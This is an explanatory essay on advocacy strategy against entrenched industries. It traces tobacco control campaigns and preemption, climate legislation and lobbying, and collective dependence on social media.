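Campaigners had mostly tried to persuade people to stop smoking, but in the 1970s they began trying to change where people could smoke, as BMSG's *Tobacco* (2004) describes. Volunteers founded local groups such as GASP, the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, in Maryland in 1971. In 1973 the federal aviation board required non-smoking sections on airliners, and Arizona restricted smoking in some public places.

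These groups started a decade before there was good evidence that second-hand smoke causes cancer. They didn't need that evidence, because anybody could tell that smoke in a restaurant was unpleasant. The industry had spent twenty years preparing to argue about lung cancer, and the demand for protection from other people's smoke largely avoided that argument. It also weakened the industry's reply that smokers had chosen to take a risk, because the people asking for protection hadn't chosen it. Most adults did not smoke, so the majority would lose nothing if the groups succeeded.

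In a 1978 study, the Roper polling organisation told the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco companies' lobby group, that the issue of passive smoking was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women whose husbands smoked heavily had a higher risk of lung cancer. By 1986 both the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that second-hand smoke can cause the disease.

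According to the European Environment Agency, tobacco companies influenced how data on second-hand smoke were collected and interpreted from the 1970s onwards, much as they had with data on smoking in the 1950s. Landman and Glantz (2009) trace the political and administrative tactics that delayed the EPA's assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. Philip Morris itself called these tactics "sand in the gears". Stanton Glantz was a prominent campaigner as well as a researcher, but much of this account comes from the companies' own files. By 1992, hundreds of towns had already acted without waiting for the federal government.

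### Why the companies lost in town halls

In 1978 and 1980, Californian campaigners put restrictions on smoking in public places to a statewide vote. The tobacco industry paid for large advertising campaigns and won both times. The campaigners kept their organisation and took the same demand to city councils. Political scientists call this a *change of venue*, which means moving a dispute to an institution where one's opponents are weaker.

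Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said "We could never win at the local level", a remark quoted in Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017). Councillors need little money to get elected and often know the people who speak at meetings, so a lobbyist from out of town stands out. The companies also had to fight in many places at once, while campaigners who lost in one town could try the next with the same draft ordinance. In the timing model, this means that campaigners kept most of their chance of winning later after a local defeat. When San Francisco restricted smoking at work in 1983, the industry spent over $1 million trying to overturn the ordinance in a ballot, and narrowly lost.

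By the end of 1995, about 1,006 communities had passed a tobacco ordinance, according to *Preemption in tobacco control. Review of an emerging public health problem*. States have often followed once enough of their towns have acted, as *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* points out.

In 1988 California's campaigners returned to the statewide ballot with Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and set aside a fifth of the money for health education. The industry spent more than $20 million against it, but 58 percent of voters approved it. After ten years of local campaigns and the 1986 reports, opponents had a harder case to make. Hospitals and doctors had joined the campaign, since they would receive part of the revenue. The state used its share of the revenue to run advertisements about the industry's conduct. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco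 Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* examines how the companies and their allies then tried to hinder the programme, which campaigners had to keep defending in the legislature.

### Preemption as the industry's answer

If tobacco companies could not win town by town, they could try preemption, which meant getting states to pass laws that stopped towns from setting their own tobacco rules. Lobbying at the state level suited them because their lobbyists had long relationships with a few dozen important legislators in state capitals. MMWR's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999) dates the first such law to New Jersey in 1982. By the mid-1990s the industry had secured preemptive laws in 29 states. Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote in 1994 that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states".

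Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, describe the usual pattern of preemption. Soon after the first towns in a state restricted smoking or began to consider it, a state bill appeared that combined a weak statewide restriction with a ban on stronger local ones. Organisations allied with the industry argued in public for a "level playing field" between businesses. Legislators could vote for the bill and tell constituents that it was a smoking restriction.

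In 1994 Philip Morris sponsored California's Proposition 188, which looked like a strict smoking law but would have replaced tougher local ordinances. Campaigners publicised who was paying for it, and about 70 percent of voters rejected it. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 11* includes an organisational chart of the company's front groups in the state.

The harm preemption did is hard to measure because states friendly to tobacco were more likely to adopt it. Mowery and colleagues found an average of 35 local smoking ordinances in states with preemption and 81 in the others, but the numbers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. After they adjusted for tobacco taxes, region and other factors, smokers in states with preemption were still less likely to support smoke-free places. Mowery and colleagues suggest that people there had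 missed the local debates and the experience of living under the rules. They also cite a study in Oregon, where a state law barred new local ordinances but let existing ones stand. Non-smoking bar and restaurant workers in towns without an ordinance had more of a tobacco carcinogen in their bodies than those in towns that already had one.

Preemption is slow to undo. *Preemption in Tobacco Control* found that states had fully repealed 10 of 25 laws that preempted smoke-free rules, and that repeal took 11 years on average. In March 2018, 23 states still had some form of tobacco preemption, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*.

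### Leaked documents and the states' lawsuits

For forty years smokers and their families had sued cigarette companies without collecting any damages. The companies outspent the plaintiffs, disputed the science and argued that smokers knew the risk. The two arguments contradict each other, but each could persuade some jurors.

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers and Glantz's office at the University of California, San Francisco, had copies of thousands of pages that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had taken from a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Campaigners could now show that the industry's own lawyers had privately accepted the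 evidence it was disputing.

That May, Mississippi sued the companies for the cost of treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. Other states filed similar suits, often with private lawyers who would be paid only if they won. In 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, broke with the other companies and settled, and it later handed over documents. Minnesota's case forced the industry to disclose millions more pages. Lawyers suing social media firms have since used a similar approach.

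In June 1997 the companies and the states' lawyers proposed a national deal. The industry would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for limits on future lawsuits. Many health campaigners objected to the limits, and the Senate wrote a tougher bill that left out most of them. The companies spent about $40 million on advertisements against the bill, and it failed in June 1998.

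Four states had meanwhile settled separately for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies would pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to end billboard advertising and the use of cartoons, and to close the Tobacco Institute and the research council. The political scientist Derthick was puzzled that such different states, some with tobacco farms and factories, would all agree. One explanation is that the companies would raise prices nationwide to cover the payments, so smokers in a state that refused would have paid the higher prices while the state received nothing.

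Consumption per adult fell by 7.6 percent in 1999, the steepest fall since 1932. The second steepest fall since then, 6.7 percent, came in 1983, the year the federal cigarette tax doubled. Price rises seem to have caused steep falls in smoking, which years of warnings had not. But the settlement gave the states an interest in the industry's survival, because the payments shrink when sales fall, and most states spent little of the money on preventing smoking.

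The federal government's case took longer. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found the major companies liable for racketeering because they had hidden the risks of smoking for decades. She ordered them to publish corrections. *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, from the American Lung Association, reports that appeals delayed the advertisements carrying those corrections until 2017.

### Smoking today and bans by year of birth

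About 42.4 percent of American adults smoked in 1965. By 2025, 9.1 percent smoked and 6.7 percent used electronic cigarettes (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, 2026). Total US consumption was 640 billion cigarettes in 1981. According to the FTC, the largest manufacturers sold 173.5 billion in 2022. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) attributes the decline to taxes, smoke-free laws, public education and help with quitting. It also says that smoking still kills nearly 500,000 Americans a year and that the federal government has closed the CDC's smoking office.

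Some governments now want to end tobacco sales gradually through a *generational ban*, which forbids shops to sell tobacco to anyone born after a certain date, however old they become. The ban accounts for dependence by exempting existing adult smokers. The UK's ban became law in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027, it will be illegal to sell tobacco in the UK to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. The Maldives brought in a similar ban in November 2025.

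Elsewhere, generational bans are at an earlier stage. A committee of the French National Assembly added one to the 2027 social security budget bill, according to Génération sans tabac's *En France, la commission des affaires sociales adopte l'interdiction générationnelle*, but the committee's vote does not make it law. The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026) reports that Ireland's health department is considering a ban, and Calgary Journal's *Behind the push to make smoking and vaping illegal for a generation* (2026) covers a campaign in Canada. In the United States, local governments are again the ones adopting bans. Brookline, Massachusetts, adopted one in 2020, the state's highest court upheld it in 2024, and other towns have followed.

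New Zealand passed a generational ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. The incoming finance minister had said that tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Writing for the libertarian Reason Foundation, Bentley (2026) objects in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes* that such bans undermine adult freedom and ignore the failures of prohibition. The concern about freedom is real, because two adults born a day apart can have different rights for the rest of their lives. The British law will be the first large test of whether generational bans repeat the failures of prohibition.

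### Where the comparison with tobacco breaks down

Campaigners against many other products, including AI, have compared their opponents with cigarette companies. Critics of the comparison point out that cigarettes harm people even when used as intended, and that society would lose little if everyone stopped smoking. A government can therefore aim to shrink the whole tobacco industry. That goal makes no sense for cars, medicines or software, because people want to keep most of their benefits while reducing particular harms.

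*The perils of ignoring history*, a study of the food industry, concedes that food is obviously different from tobacco, but says that companies in both industries have responded in similar ways to concern about their products. This seems the right way to use the tobacco case. Campaigners can learn from it to recognise tactics, but it doesn't settle whether a new technology is harmful or how strictly a government should limit it.

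Copying the whole tobacco campaign could do damage. Health officials eventually learned to keep cigarette companies out of policymaking, but a regulator of a complex technology may need the makers' data and engineers. DuPont's change of position on CFCs helped the ozone treaty, and a campaign that had treated the company as impossible to persuade might have lost that help. Campaigners who assume every sceptical scientist works for the industry may also miss a mistake in their own evidence.

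### Responding to disputed science

Campaigners can best answer doubt about the evidence through a body that the industry has trouble rejecting, such as Terry's committee. This takes time, and the 1964 report led only to a warning label. It is worth doing when officials cite uncertainty as their reason for not acting, and less useful when they already accept the evidence.

It is quicker to ask for something that does not depend on the disputed claim. Campaigners for non-smokers' rights did this when they asked for clean air in restaurants. For another product, campaigners might ask for a right to refuse it, or for a rule that companies must tell people when they are using it on them. They can take such a demand to local governments that have the power to grant it, but a preemption bill is likely to follow soon after the first victories.

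Lawsuits are more useful at a late stage, when many people have suffered harm and the company probably has incriminating records. They can uncover evidence that public argument can't, but plaintiffs suing tobacco companies lost for forty years before Mississippi found a better legal argument. Early campaigners can help later lawsuits by asking for laws that require firms to keep test results and that protect employees who disclose them.

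Industries under pressure often offer compromises. Several of the cigarette companies' concessions left campaigners in a weaker position than they had expected. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes internal documents in which the companies treated voluntary agreements as a way to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments.

| Offer | What happened with tobacco | What to check |
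|---|---|---|
| A single state or national standard | Weak state laws blocked stronger local ones | Does the text let lower governments go further? |
| A warning label | Companies used it as a defence in court | Does the law protect the firm from lawsuits? |
| A voluntary code | Companies quietly got round British limits on marketing | Who measures compliance, and what is the penalty? |
| Education for young people | Industry programmes had no effect or increased smoking | Would the firm pay for a programme that its critics designed? |
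| Money for research | The industry's committee paid for work that left the main question open | Can researchers choose the question and publish without permission? |
| Giving up a practice | Leaving television also ended the free anti-smoking messages | What will the firm stop losing? |

The industry also amended genuine health bills to add preemption, so before negotiations start, a coalition should agree on which clauses would make it withdraw its support. Otherwise some members will accept a late change because they have already promised their supporters a law.

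Refusing an offer has drawbacks too. After the 1997 deal collapsed, the states received about a third less money than the companies had offered, and the FDA did not get authority over tobacco until 2009. The campaigners who opposed the deal kept the right to sue, which some of them valued more. But they had compared the offer with a stronger bill they wanted, which Congress did not pass.

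## When the economy runs on the product: climate

Ending the use of fossil fuels, unlike ending smoking, would change how people heat their homes and get to work, because fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Limits on them raise costs for firms and households now, while most of the benefit comes decades later and much of it goes to people in other countries. Scientists, including some who worked for an oil company, forecast the warming early and fairly accurately, so ignorance does not explain the long delay in acting.

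### What Exxon's scientists forecast

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's forecasts with what happened. They found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Company scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

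A projection passed the test if the gap between its rate of warming and the observed rate could be statistical error. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63 percent. If all the projections in one graph count as a single forecast, 10 of 12 passed, or 83 percent. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent models of the period. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

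Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, manufacturing doubt as cigarette companies had done.

Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares, but anyone can repeat their comparison with the temperature record. A more serious reservation is that the company could not be certain of even its accurate forecasts when it made them, and the earliest of the 16 predicted too much warming. The study is strong evidence that the company misled the public, but weaker evidence that honesty would have led to early limits on emissions, because Congress did not impose any after Hansen gave it much the same warning in 1988.

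### Three peaks of attention

Public attention to climate change has peaked three times, and each peak led to some kind of law or treaty.

| Peak | What drew attention | What governments adopted | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony during a hot, dry American summer | A 1992 United Nations treaty without binding cuts | A US energy tax in 1993; US ratification of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol |
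| 2006 to 2009 | Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a UN scientific report | Stricter US fuel economy standards in 2007; Britain's Climate Change Act in 2008 | A national cap on US emissions |
| 2018 to 2019 | School strikes and street protests | Legal targets of net zero emissions by 2050 in Britain (2019) and the EU (2021) | The Green New Deal resolution in the US Senate |

Governments found it easiest to promise research, set distant targets or regulate a single product. American proposals that would have raised energy prices across the economy failed each time.

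The US response to acid rain shows that environmental laws had a chance in the late 1980s. According to VoxEU, an economics website, concern about damaged forests and lakes led Congress to pass a law in 1990 that aimed to halve sulphur dioxide emissions. Power plants received tradable permits to pollute, and the cuts cost less than expected. Plants could fit filters or buy cleaner coal and go on selling electricity as before, but there was no equally cheap way to burn coal without releasing carbon dioxide.

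Opponents of climate policy organised after the first peak. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes a study of 141 English-language books that disputed environmental problems between 1972 and 2005. Conservative think tanks had published 130 of them or had ties to their authors, and the books began to multiply in the 1990s. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in Congress, on votes scored by the environmental group the League of Conservation Voters, grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Voters moved apart much less. Skocpol doesn't claim that the books caused the split, but the books suggest that the campaign after 1988 alerted its opponents without winning anything that would restrain them.

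### What moved American concern

In Gallup polls cited by The Journalist's Resource, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007. It then fell to 28 percent in 2010, although the scientific evidence had not weakened.

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain such swings. They combined 74 surveys into a single quarterly measure of concern from 2002 to 2010, because polling firms ask about climate irregularly and word their questions differently. They then tested whether concern moved with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, politicians' behaviour and advocacy groups' campaigning, while accounting for the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and scientific information had very little.

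Signals from party leaders affected public concern most. According to Skocpol's summary of the results, concern fell when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills, and rose when Democrats spoke about the threat. A weak economy and rising war casualties also reduced concern, though she calls those effects modest. Politicians respond to voters as well as leading them, so the study can't fully separate cause from effect. It also measured concern rather than salience.

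Republican strategists had already used this kind of signalling. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse*, describe a 2002 memo in which the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republican candidates to emphasise scientific uncertainty and say that they must not rush to judgement. Once the parties disagree openly, people have already heard from their own side what to make of a new scientific report when it reaches them. Brulle and Jenkins concluded that a campaign based only on education was unlikely to raise concern or sustain support. Campaigners therefore benefit from finding sponsors in both parties before either has adopted a position, because finding them afterwards is much harder.

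### Waxman-Markey and the insider campaign

The most serious attempt to limit American emissions was a 2009 bill named after two Democratic congressmen, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and more than 80 percent below it by 2050. Its main instrument was *cap and trade*, in which the government sets a total limit on emissions, issues permits that add up to it, and lets companies buy and sell them. If one power plant can avoid a ton of emissions for $10 and another only for $40, the first makes the cut and sells its spare permit to the second, so the same reduction costs $10 instead of $40.

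Supporters had been trying to pass a cap-and-trade bill for years. Earlier bills won 43 votes in the Senate in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008, but they needed 60 to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. In January 2007 more than two dozen company heads and environmental leaders launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which published a detailed plan two years later. The House passed the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. The Senate never voted on a version of it, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010.

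Skocpol blames the failure on a campaign that bargained with insiders while Republican support was becoming harder to win. USCAP's leaders assumed that business support would bring Republican votes, and they counted on Senator John McCain, who had co-sponsored the 2003 and 2005 bills. He withdrew his support, and no Republican senator replaced him. Companies also had a stronger bargaining position inside USCAP, because they could help write the bill while belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it. Environmental groups needed a deal and had no such alternative, so they kept conceding free permits and other exceptions.

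Public campaigning was left to advertisements, which she considered too vague. In May 2009 only 24 percent of Americans told a pollster they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and said it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

She compares this with the campaign for health insurance reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition with a budget of $47 million, spent two years linking unions and community groups in dozens of states, and could press wavering Democrats in their own districts. The climate campaign had more money, since Al Gore's organisation alone received $80 million to $100 million a year, but most of its spending on public outreach went to media campaigns. A second climate group sent about 200 organisers to 28 states, but only after the House had voted on the climate bill.

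Several people who had followed or joined the campaign disagreed. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP was the strongest part of the campaign and the main reason the bill passed the House. He argued that the 2008 election had opened a short policy window, which left campaigners no time to build a mass movement first. He thought they did try to organise outside Washington, but did it badly.

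Joe Romm, another supporter of the bill, argued in Grist that the biggest mistake was failing to use budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some bills with 51 votes. He also blamed President Obama for putting health care first and saying little about climate. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation.

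Romm's own evidence partly supports her. He recounts a March 2009 meeting at which Reid raised the idea of reconciliation. Jim Rogers, head of the power company Duke Energy, and Fred Krupp, head of the Environmental Defense Fund, talked him out of it. Krupp's group therefore helped to defend the 60-vote requirement that later stopped its own bill. Rogers saw that requirement as insurance that the bill would suit his company.

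The journalist David Roberts raised a harder objection in Grist. He pointed out that the health coalition had only kept Democrats together, without persuading any Republican senators. Democrats from coal and oil states, he argued, would never agree to a carbon cap, so a climate movement would have needed to be much larger than the health coalition Skocpol admired.

Roberts is probably right that copying the health campaign would not have saved the bill. But Pooley's point about time supports starting earlier, because a campaign that waits for a window before organising in the states will run out of time. The window also opened late, after concern had begun to fall in mid-2007. That was before the financial crisis and a year and a half before USCAP had a finished plan.

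### What lobbying did to the bill

Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress about climate change from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9 percent of all lobbying spending. He based the estimate on 64,162 federal disclosure reports that contained terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade". Electric utilities spent $554 million, the fossil fuel sector $370 million and transport $252 million. Environmental groups and renewable energy companies spent far less.

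The yearly figures may be more useful to a campaigner. Lobbying spending never exceeded $50 million a year from 2000 to 2006, then reached $362 million in 2009, when a law looked most likely. Anyone who judged the opposition by its lobbying in 2006 would have badly underestimated it. Low spending can mean that nobody has threatened an industry yet, rather than that the industry is weak.

These totals don't show who was for the bill. Brulle cites research showing that utilities with a lot of gas-fired capacity lobbied for climate legislation, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. He also cites Grumbach's finding that some companies belonged both to USCAP and to a coal industry group that opposed the bill. Grumbach saw their support as a hedge in case Congress passed something anyway.

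Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, identified winners and losers without relying on what companies said. During 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether a US cap-and-trade law would pass, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of its chances. They compared this price with companies' share prices. For example, if the bill's chances rose by 10 percentage points and an oil company's shares fell by half a percent more than the wider market could explain, certain passage would cost the company about 5 percent of its value.

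Meng and Rode compared each firm's expected gain or loss from the bill with what it spent on lobbying. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. Expected winners and losers spent similar amounts, according to Gabbatiss (2019), *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*. General Electric was among the expected winners, and Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart were among the expected losers. But the losers' spending had more effect. Fernandez (2019), *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*, reports that Meng and Rode put these results into a model of how competing firms influence a bill, and calculated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent. An earlier estimate put the climate damage from losing the bill at $467 billion, and 13 percent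 of that is about $60 billion.

The 13-point estimate depends on the model, on the betting market being well informed, and on data from publicly traded companies. Even if it is right, the bill would have had only slightly better than an even chance of passing without any lobbying. Meng and Rode could not tell why lobbying by companies that stood to lose from the bill was more effective. One likely reason is that these companies only had to stop a bill, an advantage Baumgartner and colleagues also found for defenders of existing policy. emLab, Meng's research group, adds that each extra dollar of lobbying had less effect than the one before, for both sides. A poorly funded group's first dollars may therefore have more effect than the last dollars spent by a richer opponent.

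Meng and Rode suggest giving more free permits to the firms most likely to fight a bill. Skocpol would sell the permits and give the money to the public in annual cheques large enough to cover most families' higher energy bills. A government can't use the same permit to win over both a coal company and its customers. Free permits seem the better choice when opposition from a few firms is keeping a bill from the last votes it needs. Cheques might make a law more durable, but Roberts noted that polls showed little enthusiasm for them and that many people did not trust the government to send them.

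Delay also reduced what a compromise could achieve. The campaigner Bill McKibben argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a small carbon price would have helped much more ten or twenty years earlier. A weak health law still insures some people, and Congress can extend it later, but a weak climate law lets emissions keep accumulating.

### Subsidising a rival first

In 2015 the political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that governments support clean energy industries before putting a price on carbon. A carbon price imposes concentrated costs on well-organised firms and spreads its benefits thinly, so its opponents are stronger than its supporters. A subsidy for wind or solar power spreads its costs across taxpayers or electricity customers, while the benefits go to manufacturers, installers and landowners, who have a reason to defend it. As these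 businesses grow, they can lobby for stronger rules, including a price on their competitors' pollution.

Germany is the standard example. From 1990 it required electricity companies to buy renewable power at favourable prices, and households, farmers, cooperatives and companies became producers. When the European Union began trading carbon permits in 2005, Germany already had a renewable energy industry. Meckling and colleagues noted that many other places that priced carbon had also supported renewables first. This sequence does not prove that one policy led to the other, since places with many environmentally minded voters may adopt both.

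If the strategy works, campaigners don't need to wait for concern to peak. A subsidy can appeal to people who want jobs, cheaper power or less imported fuel, including some who doubt the climate science. It also reduces dependence on the product by creating a substitute. But subsidies are expensive, partly because they pay some people for what they would have done anyway. They also don't make burning coal more expensive, and the new industry may take decades to matter.

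The new industry also has to survive until it is strong. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied American states where utilities and fossil fuel interests attacked laws that supported clean energy.

| State | Early support | What opponents achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A renewable energy requirement from 1999 helped to build a large wind industry | They blocked a similar requirement for solar power |
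| Kansas | A 2009 law required utilities to use more renewable power | The legislature made the target voluntary in 2015 |
| Arizona | Utilities credited households for their spare solar power | Regulators cut the credit for new customers |
| Ohio | A 2008 law set targets for renewable power and efficiency | Legislators froze the targets in 2014 and cut them in 2019 |

Stokes argued that such laws often passed in a "fog of enactment", her term for neither side being able to foresee their effects. Opponents fought harder once they saw what the laws did, and in many places the new firms were still much smaller than the utilities. In Ohio, the utility FirstEnergy paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state House, who went to prison for his part in the scheme.

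The cases do not refute Meckling and colleagues, since wind companies in Texas and Kansas kept growing. Those in Kansas had met the target by 2015 and accepted its loss partly to avoid a new tax on wind power. But a firm that no longer needs a rule may not defend it, even if the climate campaign still needs it. Supporters of a clean energy law should therefore expect opponents to attack it within a few years and ask who will be large enough to resist them.

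### The 2022 law and its partial repeal

The United States tried the subsidy strategy on a national scale with the Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The Democrats had learned from 2010. They used reconciliation, dropped a plan to penalise utilities that were slow to adopt clean power, and relied mainly on tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated the cost of the climate and energy measures at about $370 billion over ten years. The Senate passed the bill on a tie-breaking vote, without any Republican support. The protests of 2018 and 2019 had helped make climate a priority for Democratic candidates, but the law required voters to give up very little.

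Companies announced many new factories in districts with Republican representatives, as the theory recommends. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the energy tax credits entirely. But in July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of the credits in a law that also extended tax cuts, and only two House Republicans voted against it. Most of the credits had no spending limit, so their cost had grown as more people and companies claimed them, and repealing them freed money for the tax cuts.

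The new law ended the credit for electric cars in September 2025 and the one for home solar panels at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, wind and solar developers had to start building by 4 July 2026 or have their projects running by the end of 2027. Nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture kept much of their support, and most credits for factories survived with new restrictions. Senators from states with a lot of wind power secured easier deadlines and helped remove a proposed tax on wind and solar projects. Congress postponed the 2022 law's fee on methane leaks, which was that law's clearest attempt to price pollution, until 2034.

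In this case a rival interest softened a repeal but did not prevent it. The firms had had less than three years to grow, so this was a short test of a strategy that took more than a decade in Germany. Their local importance mattered most when a few senators could threaten to withhold decisive votes. House members put loyalty to the party and the president ahead of factories in their districts, much as party signals had shaped public concern more than science had.

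By late 2026 the July deadline for wind and solar tax credits had passed. Democrats had won control of Congress, but President Trump could veto any attempt to restore the credits until January 2029. Regulation was not a safe alternative, because in February the Environmental Protection Agency had revoked the finding on which its limits on greenhouse gases depended. Even so, solar panels and batteries made up most of the generating capacity that American developers planned to add in 2026. Solar panels had become about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, partly because German subsidies created demand and Chinese factories met it. Manufacturers keep the knowledge that lowered their costs even if Congress withdraws tax credits or tariffs raise prices.

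### Pricing the harm or building a rival

A carbon price is usually a cheaper way to cut emissions than a subsidy, because it rewards every way of cutting them, including using less energy. It makes sense to ask for a price when there are already enough votes to pass it, or when an existing clean industry can help defend it. A subsidy is the better first demand when the old industry can block a price and a promising substitute is still expensive. But a subsidy is a poor choice if the harm will become irreversible before the substitute can grow, unless campaigners can also get direct limits on the worst uses.

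A carbon price is failing if companies keep building the plants it is meant to discourage, or if exemptions leave the largest polluters paying almost nothing. It is also at risk when an opposition party can win votes by promising to abolish it. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, after two years. Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025 even though most households had received rebates, which suggests that rebates alone may not protect a carbon price.

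Subsidies can fail while the subsidised industry is booming. If clean power only adds to the energy supply, fossil fuel use does not fall. If the cost of clean power doesn't fall either, the industry will depend on each new legislature to survive. The political test is whether the new firms lobby for limits on their competitors or only for their own tax credits. Campaigners can find out by asking the firms to endorse a particular bill that sets such limits. They can also watch how legislators vote when a repeal of the subsidy first comes up. If legislators with new factories in their districts vote for repeal, the subsidy has created jobs but not enough political protection.

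## When people use the product every day: social media

Social media companies are hard to restrict mainly because of product dependence, since people use their apps every day and expect to find their friends there. Few people would lose a job or a warm home if Instagram disappeared. Yet since 2021 campaigners have won school phone bans, a national age limit in Australia and a $17 billion settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They won these while researchers were still arguing about how much harm the apps do.

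### What students would pay to leave together

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured dependence on TikTok and Instagram among more than 1,000 American college students. Each student was first asked whether they would deactivate an account for four weeks in return for each of various sums. A random draw would decide which offer counted, so students gained nothing by overstating their price.

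The researchers then described a mass deactivation, which they said they would run if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. They asked how much each student would want to be paid to leave if everyone else taking part had the same offer. Finally, they asked what each student would choose if a random draw let that student decide for the whole group, themselves included.

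| Average value for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while everyone else stays | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leaving when the others also have an offer to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first and third answers differ so much because the first compares using the app with being the only student without it, while the third compares it with being on a campus where hardly anyone uses it. The gap between the two values is the cost of being left out, which is $79 ($55 + $24) for TikTok and $53 ($47 + $6) for Instagram. The average TikTok user in the sample is $24 worse off than if nobody had the app, but keeps using it because leaving alone would make them another $55 worse off.

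When Bursztyn and colleagues asked such users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. When the researchers ran the experiment with map apps, students still wanted money to agree to a collective exit, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies can't explain the social media result.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Only 57 percent of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers did not recruit enough students at any university. More than half of the Instagram users did not want to pay for a collective exit. Students who wanted a month off with their classmates would not necessarily support a law.

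Still, the results show a demand for a campus without TikTok that can't be seen in user numbers. No student can buy such a campus, but a school or a legislature can provide something close to it. Campaigners will overestimate resistance to a rule if they ask people only whether they would give up a product themselves, and not also whether they would want everyone to give it up.

### From privacy to children's mental health

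Campaigners took up other issues before making this demand. After the 2016 US election, they concentrated on false stories and Russian propaganda on social media. They turned to privacy in 2018, when the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Congress held hearings but passed no general privacy law. Misinformation divided the parties, because Democrats tended to want companies to remove more posts and Republicans feared that they were already removing too many. Privacy had wider support, but few of the people whose data had leaked could point to any harm from it.

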